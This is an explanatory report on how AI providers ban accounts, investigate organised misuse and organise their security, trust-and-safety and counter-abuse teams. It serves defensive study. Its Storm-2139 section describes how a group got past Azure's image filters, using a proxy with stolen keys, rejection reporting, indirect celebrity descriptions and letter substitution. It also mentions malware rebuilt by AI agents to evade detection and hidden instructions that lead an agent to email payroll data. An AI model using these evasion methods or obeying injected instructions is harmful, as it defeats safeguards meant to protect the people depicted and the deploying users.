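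A provider can say that it restricted a reply, and give the broad reason, without revealing what triggered the classifier. This still gives attackers some help, but Anthropic had already accepted that risk for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could be at least as dangerous. Providers have a better case for temporarily withholding notice while investigators trace a network of accounts, since notifying one account could alert the rest.

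### Anthropic's bans and appeals in numbers

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. The figures below come from four half-yearly updates, starting with the one for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). The last three columns are calculated from the published numbers, which are rounded.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
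|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold, so an appeal became about three times as likely to succeed. The totals don't show why. Anthropic may have banned people more hastily in 2026, reviewed appeals more carefully, or issued more bans on grounds that users can easily disprove, for example by showing where they live.

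Neither 0.37% (42,000 of the 11.4 million accounts closed) nor 10.6% (42,000 of 398,000) measures the share of Anthropic's bans that are wrongful.

The 0.37% would be the true share of wrongful bans only if every user who did not appeal deserved the ban and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly. Some innocent users surely give up or open another account. The 10.6% would apply to all bans only if people who appeal were typical of everyone banned, in which case about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. They probably aren't typical, because innocent people have more reason to appeal and someone who runs thousands of fake accounts is unlikely to fill in a form for each. The number of bans is also much higher than the number of people behind the accounts, because of reseller networks like the one with 20,000 accounts that Anthropic described.

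Timing blurs the rates further. Some appeals concern bans from an earlier period, and others may have been undecided when Anthropic counted.

In its figures for early 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy as grounds for bans. Its next update (Anthropic, 2026) added breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions. It is unclear whether the company had begun to count more kinds of ban or had only described them more fully. Someone banned for opening an account from an unsupported country may have done nothing harmful, but that ban counts as much in the total as one for fraud.

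Anthropic restricts these regions for legal and security reasons. It argues in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies controlled by governments such as China's can be forced to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

The latest total of 11.4 million bans, about 63,000 a day, also raises doubts about how much attention a person can give to each one. Spending five minutes on each would take more than 5,200 hours a day, or about 875 people working six hours every day of the week. Software probably imposed many of the bans, or reviewers approved bans for large groups of linked accounts at once. Banning accounts in bulk is sensible for a network of 20,000 fake accounts, but an innocent person whose account resembles those in the network could lose it without anyone having read any of their messages.

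Bans also cost the provider money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports on a filing for Anthropic's planned share sale. In the first nine months of 2026, customers whom Anthropic had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its $33.2 billion revenue, or about $1.7–2.3 billion. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement might affect growth, so it has a financial reason to be lenient with large customers, though the filing does not show that it has been.

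OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports but not for bans or appeals, so it can't be used for a similar comparison.

### Reports under the Digital Services Act

The EU's reporting rules ought to help because they call for the kind of figures missing from Anthropic's totals. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes the standard template, which covers median response times, the use of automated tools, and how many complaints led a company to reverse its decision.

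OpenAI's 2024 report has a section on accuracy and the possible rate of error, but the section gives no error rate for bans, so readers can't work out how many users lost their accounts by mistake. According to the report, people usually judge the violations and experts check their work. The only number on accuracy is a 42% improvement in the company's moderation classifier on an internal test, which means the classifier got better at sorting harmful from harmless content. OpenAI measured the improvement by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across different levels of recall.

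OpenAI put its figures for 2025 in a separate spreadsheet, and its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read them. OpenAI records warnings as suspensions of service, so the number of suspensions includes warnings to people who never lost access.

The decision times are also easy to misread. For a broad category such as the protection of minors, OpenAI takes the median for each subcategory and then the median of those medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory contains. Suppose one subcategory has 9,000 reports and a median of 1 hour, another has 10 reports and a median of 30 hours, and a third has 5 reports and a median of 50 hours. OpenAI's method gives 30 hours for the category, although at least half of the 9,000 reports took an hour or less. A stated median of "0 hours" means between 1 and 30 minutes.

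A median may also leave out reports that never get an answer. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form with an account in the name of a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, reporting harmful replies that ChatGPT had given about self-harm and eating disorders. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, 19 of the 20 reports went unanswered. The test was small and covered complaints about the model rather than about other users, but the form is one way for outsiders to alert the company to problems.

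Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is even narrower. It covers only the Claude app features that fall under the law, from May to December 2025, and notes that the template does not always suit such a service. The EU figures therefore can't be used to break down Anthropic's worldwide bans.

Social media companies report much higher reversal rates. Maynard calculates that very large platforms reversed their original decision in 39.1% of the complaints they decided, nearly four times Anthropic's rate for early 2026. But most of those complaints presumably concern posts rather than whole accounts, and a low rate can mean either that a company makes few mistakes or that it rarely admits them. TikTok (2025) claimed 99.2% accuracy for its moderation in the first half of 2025, yet Maynard's table shows that it reversed its decision in 46.2% of complaints.

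### Bans without an explanation

In October 2026, several Claude users complained that Anthropic had banned them right after they uploaded a Russian passport for an identity check. According to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), one of them was a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Anthropic's published rules restrict access by country and region but do not mention nationality.

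A user in Georgia received a letter that mentioned "a large number of signals" of policy violations, which staff had reviewed and confirmed. The letter did not specify the signals or the rule he had broken. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that Anthropic described identity checks as a security and compliance measure but had not publicly addressed the complaints.

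These reports come from the users themselves and don't establish that the passports caused the bans. Suspicious activity can prompt an identity check, so Anthropic may already have suspected some of these accounts. Some people with Chinese passports passed the check, although Claude is not available in China. Users who are given no specific reason for a ban can only guess at it, and nationality is an obvious guess when the ban comes moments after a passport upload.

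OpenAI users report similar experiences. A developer in Kazakhstan writes in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* that the company rejected his appeal within 24 hours and never named a violation. Another user, in a forum thread titled *Account Deactivated*, reports being told that the decision was final and that support could not give a specific reason. In its policy, OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users with details and reasons.

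Providers have good reasons to withhold some details about why they banned an account. If OpenAI told a scammer that it had linked his accounts through a payment card, he would use a different card next time. A full explanation might also expose someone who had reported him, or alert other members of his group before investigators found them. Writing individual explanations for tens of thousands of bans a day would also take a lot of staff time.

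These reasons don't justify refusing to tell users which rule they are accused of breaking. An innocent user needs to know the accusation to disprove it, and telling a scammer that he lost his account for fraud reveals little. The man in New Zealand could send proof of residence if Anthropic told him it suspected use from an unsupported country. Without that information, he has to guess what to rebut in his appeal.

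A provider's own faults can look like violations to the user. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asked on OpenAI's forum about reports of a bug. The reply confirmed that a known issue had caused OpenAI to deactivate some accounts by mistake. It said that OpenAI had fixed the problem and that users who were still locked out should contact support. According to rvarella, OpenAI had meanwhile been rejecting appeals without explanation.

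## Investigating organised misuse and sharing the findings

If the man who posed as a widowed engineer works in a scam office, banning his account does not stop his colleagues. The larger providers therefore have investigators who try to find out who else is involved, what the group does outside the chat window and who is behind it. They publish few of their cases. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported just over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025.

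### How an investigation runs

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides the work into six stages. Investigators detect suspicious activity, establish what happened, judge who did it, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share their findings.

An investigation can start with a lead from a classifier or a reviewer, but several published cases began with an outside tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that WhatsApp reported to the company. The network combined fake romances with bogus investments, gambling and fines from invented police officers. Meta told OpenAI about an account, probably in Russia, that was used to write articles for African news sites. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, helped Anthropic find a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who prepared propaganda for a local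 radio station.

Next, investigators look for the rest of the group. Shared payment cards, devices and schedules can link its accounts on the provider's service to each other, while hosting records and matching posts can link its activity elsewhere. Anthropic traced about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms to a single operator because they shared hosting. On 11 September 2025, these sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within a three-minute period.

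Investigators then have to decide who is responsible, which they call attribution. They may be sure of the country and fairly sure of the company but not know who paid for the operation.

| Operation | Provider | Who ran it, in the provider's judgement | What the provider could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed scams from Cambodia | OpenAI | A network very likely in Cambodia, and likely in or near the city of Poipet | How much the victims lost; which workers were there against their will |
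| Fake think tank | OpenAI | Users very likely in Russia | How they were connected to people in Israel who seem to have represented it |
| About 70 fake news sites | Anthropic | A French advertising agency | Which customers ordered the articles |
| Automated fake news in Bangladesh | Anthropic | One person in Gaibandha District | Whether the party it favoured was involved |

Much of the evidence comes from users' own carelessness. In a separate Cambodian case, OpenAI found that a user asking ChatGPT for tax advice had given their occupation as "scammer". Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude.

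Language and working hours are weaker clues. The staff of a supposed Hong Kong consultancy wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese characters, while Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones, so OpenAI concluded that they were really in mainland China. They were also active mostly during Chinese business hours. Those hours make some countries less likely, but they can't distinguish Hong Kong from the mainland because both are in the same time zone.

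Technical skill used to be another clue, since few groups without a government behind them could run a large hacking campaign. Anthropic no longer considers it reliable. In one of its cases, a lone French-speaking hacktivist got into the internal systems of at least 14 organisations. The hacktivist used stolen API keys for a month, so the provider's records linked the activity to the keys' owners.

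Once investigators have mapped a group, the provider bans its accounts and writes rules to detect its habits, because the same people may return under new names. The propagandist in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts. But the program behind them always requested 15 headlines, 3 invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and a rule can detect a pattern like that whoever owns the account.

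### A campaign against a Japanese politician

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI links the user to Chinese law enforcement. The six-part plan included accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings, stirring up anger about American tariffs and spreading cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped writing for a while.

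ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign, but at the end of the month the user returned and had it polish a status report on the campaign. The report covered five of the six topics, so the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user also had ChatGPT edit reports on other operations.

The status report mentioned a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found it on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October, next to memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and about tariffs. Many of the accounts were new. In November a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese appeared with the same memes. One YouTube channel used both versions for the same video, so the operators had probably corrected their own Japanese.

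This is good evidence that the user had inside knowledge of the campaign, because OpenAI received the plan before the posts appeared. The evidence on who was behind it is less direct. OpenAI connects the campaign to Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts that Meta attributed in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. One link is an X account that posted the hashtag in November and had insulted a Chinese dissident and a human-rights group in January. Another is a website that the user's reports described and that OpenAI had tied to Spamouflage in 2024. Anyone can look up the posts and the website, but the evidence linking the user to law enforcement is mainly in records that only OpenAI holds.

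The campaign had little visible effect. By 28 November, none of the YouTube channel's videos about Takaichi had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. OpenAI warns that it probably didn't find everything, since the user's report said platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

The user's other reports describe a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics. OpenAI could match some of these claims to public traces. For example, the user described spreading a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, and Voice of America reported on such a rumour in 2023, with obituaries and pictures of gravestones. The user also took credit for X's restrictions on another critic's account. X had restricted the account, but OpenAI couldn't confirm why. People who write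 progress reports for their superiors have an incentive to exaggerate, so the claims without a public trace deserve less trust.

### A Russian espionage group and its malware

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic gives the name GTG-20006 to the espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware to escape detection. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted in its plans, scans or break-ins. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and they included ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies.

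The group used AI at every stage, from researching targets and sending deceptive emails to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People still chose the targets and adjusted the automated workflows when necessary. Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case. In some influence operations described in the same report, Claude refused the most aggressive requests and the users reworded them.

The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices, especially those of people connected with Ukraine.

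These figures describe all the damage the group did, only some unknown part of which was due to AI. Anthropic calls that part "uplift" and assesses it by speed, scale and depth, but gives no estimate for this group. Russian spies were stealing mailboxes long before they had language models. The automatic rebuilding of malware is probably the most important change, because many defences work by recognising known malware. Anthropic argues that attackers could now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can write them.

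It is also hard to tell how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic mostly writes that the group used "AI", and names Claude only when discussing the workflows and the altered malware. Martin (2026) writes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the spies used Claude to take apart the drone's vision system, but Anthropic's own description of that step doesn't mention AI.

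Anthropic cautiously calls its attribution "consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Its own evidence includes a Russian-speaking operator, the choice of targets and the group's methods. Microsoft provided important support in July, when it described the same attacks on hotel Wi-Fi and, according to Martin, linked them to a part of Midnight Blizzard. The companies' agreement is more convincing because they hold different records, although Anthropic knew of Microsoft's findings when it published its own.

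Anthropic doesn't explain how it first noticed the group or when it cut off the group's access, so readers can't tell whether monitoring stopped most of the thefts or detected them afterwards.

### Why one company sees only part of an operation

Anthropic can often see an influence campaign while its operators are still writing the material, but it can't follow the texts once they leave Claude. A social media company usually notices the same campaign only after the posts appear. Evidence of the romance scam is also split between companies. The model provider has the drafts of the widowed engineer's letters, the messaging company can see which women received them, and only the bank can see who paid.

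Operators also divide their work among several models. Claude didn't generate images, so the Bangladeshi program's 1,500 image descriptions probably went to another company's model. The user in the case that began with Meta's tip asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini. According to the Chinese status reports, the operators had DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers, where no provider could monitor them.

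Google can see somewhat more than most AI companies because its Threat Intelligence Group, which publishes reports on the misuse of Gemini, also draws on Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for clients. The group can therefore sometimes compare a hacker's prompts with the traces left in a victim's network.

Some operations use a model for little more than office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes Russians who ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that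 local employees apparently produced much of the centre's research without knowing whom they worked for. A classifier that checked ChatGPT's replies only for propaganda would therefore have found little.

OpenAI and Anthropic rate such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One is for content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories are for content that spreads further. OpenAI put the Russian research centre's campaign in Category Five, the highest rating it has given so far. That rating covers the whole campaign, including the work of the unwitting employees, so readers can infer little from it about how much ChatGPT contributed.

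Another OpenAI case comes closer to separating the effect of the text from the effect of the audience. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The tweets were worded differently, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but the number of followers is a much more likely explanation for such a large gap than the wording.

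### How companies share their findings

Anyone who might recognise an operation can read a public report about it, but so can the people who run it. Providers therefore also share some findings privately. For instance, after WhatsApp's tip about the Cambodian scammers, OpenAI passed further leads to other companies and the authorities.

Security teams can make the most direct use of technical indicators, such as the web domains, network addresses and account names that a group has used. They can search their own records for these indicators and block them. Martin points out that Anthropic published indicators with its cases, which OpenAI did not do in a similar report. Indicators go out of date, however, so a list of known malware helps only briefly against a group like GTG-20006.

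Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models and safeguards, threats to them, and capabilities that could be dangerous. Under the agreement, a company that discovers a new way round its safeguards can warn its competitors before attackers try it on their models. Outsiders can't judge how well this works, because they don't see what the members exchange.

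Through the Lantern programme, technology companies share information about child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies that work against online child abuse, launched the programme in 2023, and OpenAI had joined by November 2026. A participating company that finds an account breaking its child-safety rules can share signals such as the email address, the username or the fingerprint of an abuse image. Other participants then check whether the signal matches anything on their own services.

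This can help when an adult meets a child in an online game and moves the conversation to a private messaging app, since neither company sees the whole approach. Each participant has to review the match and make its own decision. Without that review, a mistaken report from one company could cause an innocent person to lose accounts on many services.

### How far the reports can be trusted

Threat reports are good evidence that particular people used a model for particular tasks, but poor evidence of how common misuse is, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Martin notes that security experts largely applauded Anthropic's September report, although it gives no overall figures for the misuse the company detects.

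Even Anthropic's largest published sample, 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, is selective. In Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, the company explains that it included only the banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. An attacker who runs a whole break-in through Claude leaves a much more detailed record than one who asks three questions, so the sample probably exaggerates how much the typical attacker relies on AI.

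Published reports cover only the operations that someone detected, and undetected ones may differ. The Iranian propagandists told Claude where they worked, but a more disciplined group would reveal less, and its requests might look like ordinary translation or programming. The low audience figures in many reports are also hard to interpret. AI-written propaganda may rarely work, or providers may mostly catch the clumsy campaigns and stop others before they find an audience.

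Outsiders can't inspect the logs, so they have to trust the provider's account of what users wrote. That is harder when the provider has an interest in the subject. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes accounts, probably in China, that spread complaints about data centres raising electricity prices, and X accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI needs data centres and was a target of the campaign, so it benefits if readers associate such complaints with a foreign government. But it acknowledges that the public's concerns are legitimate and existed before the campaign. It put the activity in Category One, the lowest on the scale, which makes it less likely that OpenAI inflated the case.

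A successful ban may only move the misuse elsewhere. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, and its operators had Chinese models that no American company could stop them from using. OpenAI (2025) had to return to Stop News, a propaganda operation it had first reported in October 2024. A provider can count the accounts it closes, but it usually can't find out whether the people behind them gave up, opened new accounts or switched to another model.

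Still, other people can check some of the claims in the reports. OpenAI identified the fake think tank as the International Burke Institute, whose website listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation. None had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The French newspaper Le Monde published its own investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank* (2026). These checks make it much harder to dismiss the case as a company's invention, although they cannot confirm what the operators typed into ChatGPT.

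Publishing such cases also exposes the provider to bad publicity, such as headlines about spies using Anthropic's Claude. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, pointed out that the public knew about the spies only because Anthropic had investigated them. He warned that companies would stop sharing these findings unless someone rewarded them for it or required it. He works in the industry he was defending, but his concern is reasonable, because a provider that publishes nothing can look safer than one that investigates thoroughly.

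## How security, trust-and-safety and counter-abuse teams divide the work

Suppose the man who posed as a widowed engineer loses his accounts and buys access through an API key stolen from the Swedish shop that runs its customer assistant on Azure OpenAI. A security engineer would treat this as a stolen credential. A trust-and-safety reviewer would question why a shop's account was generating love letters, and a counter-abuse engineer would notice that its traffic had tripled overnight. If each of them acts alone, the company may suspend the shop, which is a victim, and leave the man free to use another stolen key.

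### Where the three functions came from

Security is the oldest function, because companies had to keep intruders out of their computers long before they let strangers publish on them. Trust and safety developed at online marketplaces such as eBay, where buyers had to send money to sellers they had never met. Social networks later needed it to write and apply rules about posts. Trust and safety protects people, including many who never use the service.

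Counter-abuse grew largely out of fighting email spam and fake ad clicks. It protects the service from fraud and automation, which do harm mainly through volume. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes a typical opponent, a group in Vietnam called Storm-1152 that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold other criminals access to them. Microsoft formed a team from several departments and an outside company, Arkose Labs, and went to court in December 2023 to seize the group's websites.

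Sign-ups then fell by about 60%. Microsoft's algorithms and partners judged a similar share of sign-ups abusive, so most of the lost sign-ups were probably fake. This drop is a better measure of success than a count of bans, which also goes up when more fake accounts are created.

The table shows how AI companies usually divide the work. It is partly inferred, because companies describe their teams' duties in more detail than the teams' targets.

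| | Security | Trust and safety | Counter-abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | Systems, data and staff | People and the usage rules | The service and its revenue |
| Main data | Login records, network traffic, staff devices | Flagged conversations, earlier violations | Sign-ups, payments, devices, volume of use |
| Tools | Intrusion alerts, control of keys and passwords | Classifiers, written policies, review queues | Account-linking software, rate limits, identity checks |
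| Measure of success | Time taken to notice and contain a break-in | Precision, recall, bans overturned on appeal | Fake accounts stopped, money lost, honest users delayed |
| Typical decision | Revoke a stolen key | Ban a scammer | Hold back 500 similar new accounts |

These goals can conflict. When the counter-abuse team blocks more sign-ups, its figures improve, but the trust-and-safety team gets more appeals from honest people. Security staff want to revoke a stolen key within minutes, but an investigator may want to leave it working for another day to trace who is using it.

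These teams' work also overlaps more at an AI company than at a marketplace, because a single request to a model can use someone else's account, break the content rules and come from an automated scheme.

### How four companies arrange the work

Most of what outsiders know about how these teams divide the work comes from job advertisements. These show what a company wants a team to do, which may differ from what the team actually does.

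Anthropic assigns most of the work to one department, Safeguards, whose specialists range from policy writers to engineers. In August 2025, Anthropic said that the department also works on models before release. For example, when the department found that Claude's computer-use tool could help spammers, it built new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for suspicious accounts before launch.

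By July 2026, Anthropic had divided much of its enforcement by type of harm. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at the company for people to prevent dangerous misuse, including specialists in explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. The analyst described in Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) reviews flagged accounts, decides what to do about them and escalates unclear or severe cases. The analyst also tells the policy team about gaps in the rules and reports the classifiers' mistakes to engineers.

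Anthropic's account abuse team does what other companies might call counter-abuse. In February 2026, Anthropic sought an analyst to link accounts using graph data, where accounts are points and a shared card or device is a line between them. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026) also lists identity checks, regional restrictions and resellers as part of the team's work. Anthropic files that job under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)" in its recruitment system.

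Security appears to be separate from trust-and-safety and counter-abuse work. Anthropic's job posting for an *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence*, online in April 2026, describes a role protecting the company's people, data and infrastructure, partly through sensitive interviews about insider threats.

OpenAI spreads the work over more departments, according to job advertisements online in June 2026. The advertised *Technical Abuse Investigator* job is in Intelligence and Investigations, which detects, investigates and disrupts misuse. Partner teams use the department's findings to write policies and build safeguards. A July advertisement for a *Strategic Narrative and Impact Lead, Intelligence and Investigations* also lists geopolitics and quantitative analysis among the department's skills.

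OpenAI's *Fraud & Risk Analyst* advertises a job in Account & Platform Integrity, a Trust & Safety team that handles fraud, impersonation and account-level threats. The engineers are in a third department, Applied Engineering, which also builds ChatGPT. It includes the Integrity team described in the engineering manager advertisement *TLM, Integrity* and the fraud engineers described in *Software Engineer, Scaled Abuse*. By August, *Software Engineer, Integrity Foundations* described shared infrastructure for defending against financial abuse and large-scale attacks.

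These arrangements can change quickly. In August 2025, OpenAI still had its fraud analysts in the Support organisation, alongside the people who help customers.

One attack, which Microsoft described in May 2025, gives the clearest picture of how the company divides the work. Its AI Incident Detection and Response team spotted and contained the attack, and its Digital Crimes Unit, which includes lawyers, investigators and data analysts, took the suspects to court. Other executives were responsible for digital safety and for responsible AI. Microsoft's Azure documentation does not specify which department's employees review flagged prompts.

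Less is publicly known about Google's teams other than its Threat Intelligence Group. In its published rules for the Gemini API, Google doesn't say whether the employees who assess flagged traffic work in trust and safety, security or the product team.

For all four companies, these descriptions leave out how many people do each job and who has the last word when two teams disagree.

### Who handles which incident

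The assignments below are a sensible default based on those descriptions, but some companies may divide the work differently. "Decides" means choosing the response, and "acts" means carrying it out.

| Incident | Detects | Decides | Acts | Needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen API keys resold to others | Trust and safety, from forbidden content; counter-abuse, from a jump in use | Security | Security revokes the keys; counter-abuse blocks the resellers | The keys' owners, the cloud host, lawyers |
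| Scam network | Counter-abuse, by linking accounts; reviewers, from the messages | Trust and safety, with threat intelligence advising on timing | Counter-abuse closes the accounts together | Messaging companies, banks, sometimes police |
| Threat of violence | A classifier, then a trust-and-safety reviewer | A senior trust-and-safety manager, with a lawyer | Trust and safety bans the user; a designated person contacts police if necessary | Security, if the threat concerns the company's staff |
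| Mass copying of a model | Counter-abuse | Threat intelligence, with security and lawyers | Counter-abuse closes groups of accounts | Cloud hosts, resellers, other providers |
| Malicious instructions in a document an agent reads | A check on the agent's input or next action; the user | Security | Engineers stop the action and improve the defence | The user, the deployer, trust and safety |

Trust and safety teams need to know when an outsider has given an agent hidden instructions to steal data, because the agent's log may look as if the user ordered the theft. A reviewer who sees only that the agent emailed a company's payroll to a stranger could ban the user, who was the intended victim.

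A threat of violence needs early attention from someone senior, because reviewers will disagree about whether to involve the police, and outsiders may later dispute the decision, as they did in OpenAI's Tumbler Ridge case. A specialist can help with the first judgement. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Violence and Extremism* role, listed online in July 2026, combines policy enforcement with threat analysis and model testing.

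Copying a model from its answers is the hardest incident to assign to a team. The company loses intellectual property, as it might in a break-in, but the copier may have paid for every answer. OpenAI lists "IP theft" among the subjects its Integrity data scientists work on, along with bot detection and fraud. That makes sense because the evidence is mostly in account and usage records.

### How Microsoft handled stolen keys in the Storm-2139 case

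In July 2024, Microsoft's AI Incident Detection and Response team noticed that someone was using a customer's API key to make sexualised pictures of celebrities. According to Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered the forbidden content first and found out afterwards that the keys were stolen.

The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. The team then escalated the case to a company-wide security response. Microsoft calls the group behind the thefts Storm-2139. Some members built the tools, others adapted and resold them, and their customers made the pictures. The keys came from Azure customers who had left them exposed on a public platform.

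A customer of the group did not need to write any code. Each picture went through these steps:

1. The customer typed a description into a program called de3u.
2. The program sent it to the group's proxy, a server that passes messages on.
3. The proxy forwarded it to Azure as a request carrying a stolen key, so that it looked like a request from the key's owner.
4. Azure made the picture, and the proxy saved a copy on a rented computer in Virginia.
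5. The proxy sent the result back to the customer.

The group also tried to get past Microsoft's filters. The de3u program tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts and reported when Azure had rejected one, so users could learn what the filters blocked. Some users described a celebrity's appearance instead of giving the name, and others replaced letters with subscripts. They made thousands of harmful pictures.

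Undated slides published by NCSL, an association of US state legislatures, list Microsoft's response, which included fixes in all three functions. For security, Microsoft replaced 379 compromised keys and notified their owners. For trust and safety, it strengthened its content safeguards and reported abusive images and prompts to the US child-protection centre NCMEC. For counter-abuse, it built new internal checks for fraud and abuse.

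Replacing keys protected their owners, but the group could still look for new ones. Microsoft therefore sued ten unidentified people on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The company accused them of breaking laws on computer intrusion, copyright, trademarks and organised crime.

A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. SC Media reports that Microsoft could redirect the site's traffic to its Digital Crimes Unit for analysis, and that the court let it start collecting evidence from others sooner than usual. Masada, a lawyer in the unit, wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the seizure would also help the unit work out how the group made money.

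The lawsuit then led to evidence that Microsoft could not have found in its own logs. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the group guessed at each other's identities online, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame the others. One tip described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, but that number could be far off because the people writing in were trying to shift blame. Others published the lawyers' names, personal details and some photographs.

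Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

The amended complaint includes seven users whom Microsoft had not yet identified by name. Four had made forbidden pictures. The other three had accessed the service unlawfully but did not appear to have broken its content rules. An accurate classifier would not have flagged their pictures, so only a check on who was using the keys could have caught them.

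Microsoft argues that the case was a powerful deterrent, but its evidence is mostly the group's reaction, and it gives no figures on whether thefts of AI keys fell. Its online list of past operations, as of July 2026, mentions prison sentences in a different case but no verdict in this one. Thieves have also become more efficient. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using AI agents to search GitHub, a code-sharing site, for the passwords that applications use to identify themselves.

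### One combined team or several

Stolen API keys are a good reason to have a combined team. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Account Takeover & Credential Abuse* (2026) says hacked customers and deliberate abusers "can look identical in the data". An analyst may need the content of the requests, a list of leaked keys and the customer's earlier usage to tell them apart. Someone who can see all three is less likely to ban a customer whose key was stolen.

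Anthropic wanted the new analyst to handle every step when a customer's account is hacked, from detecting the hack and revoking access to notifying the customer and deciding when to restore the account. The advertisement describes the existing approach as "ad hoc incident response", so even a company with a combined department did not yet have a routine process for hacked accounts in July 2026.

A combined team can also save time. If each team takes four hours to start on a new case, a case that passes through three teams in turn waits a total of 12 hours, but only four if all three start together. If a reseller's customers are making 300 pictures an hour with a stolen key, they make 2,400 more pictures in the extra eight hours.

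One advantage of separate teams is independence. If a reviewer reads conversations out of curiosity, the people who investigate should not report to the reviewer's manager. Enforcement also needs some distance from sales, because customers that break the rules can bring in a lot of money, as Anthropic's filing for its share sale shows.

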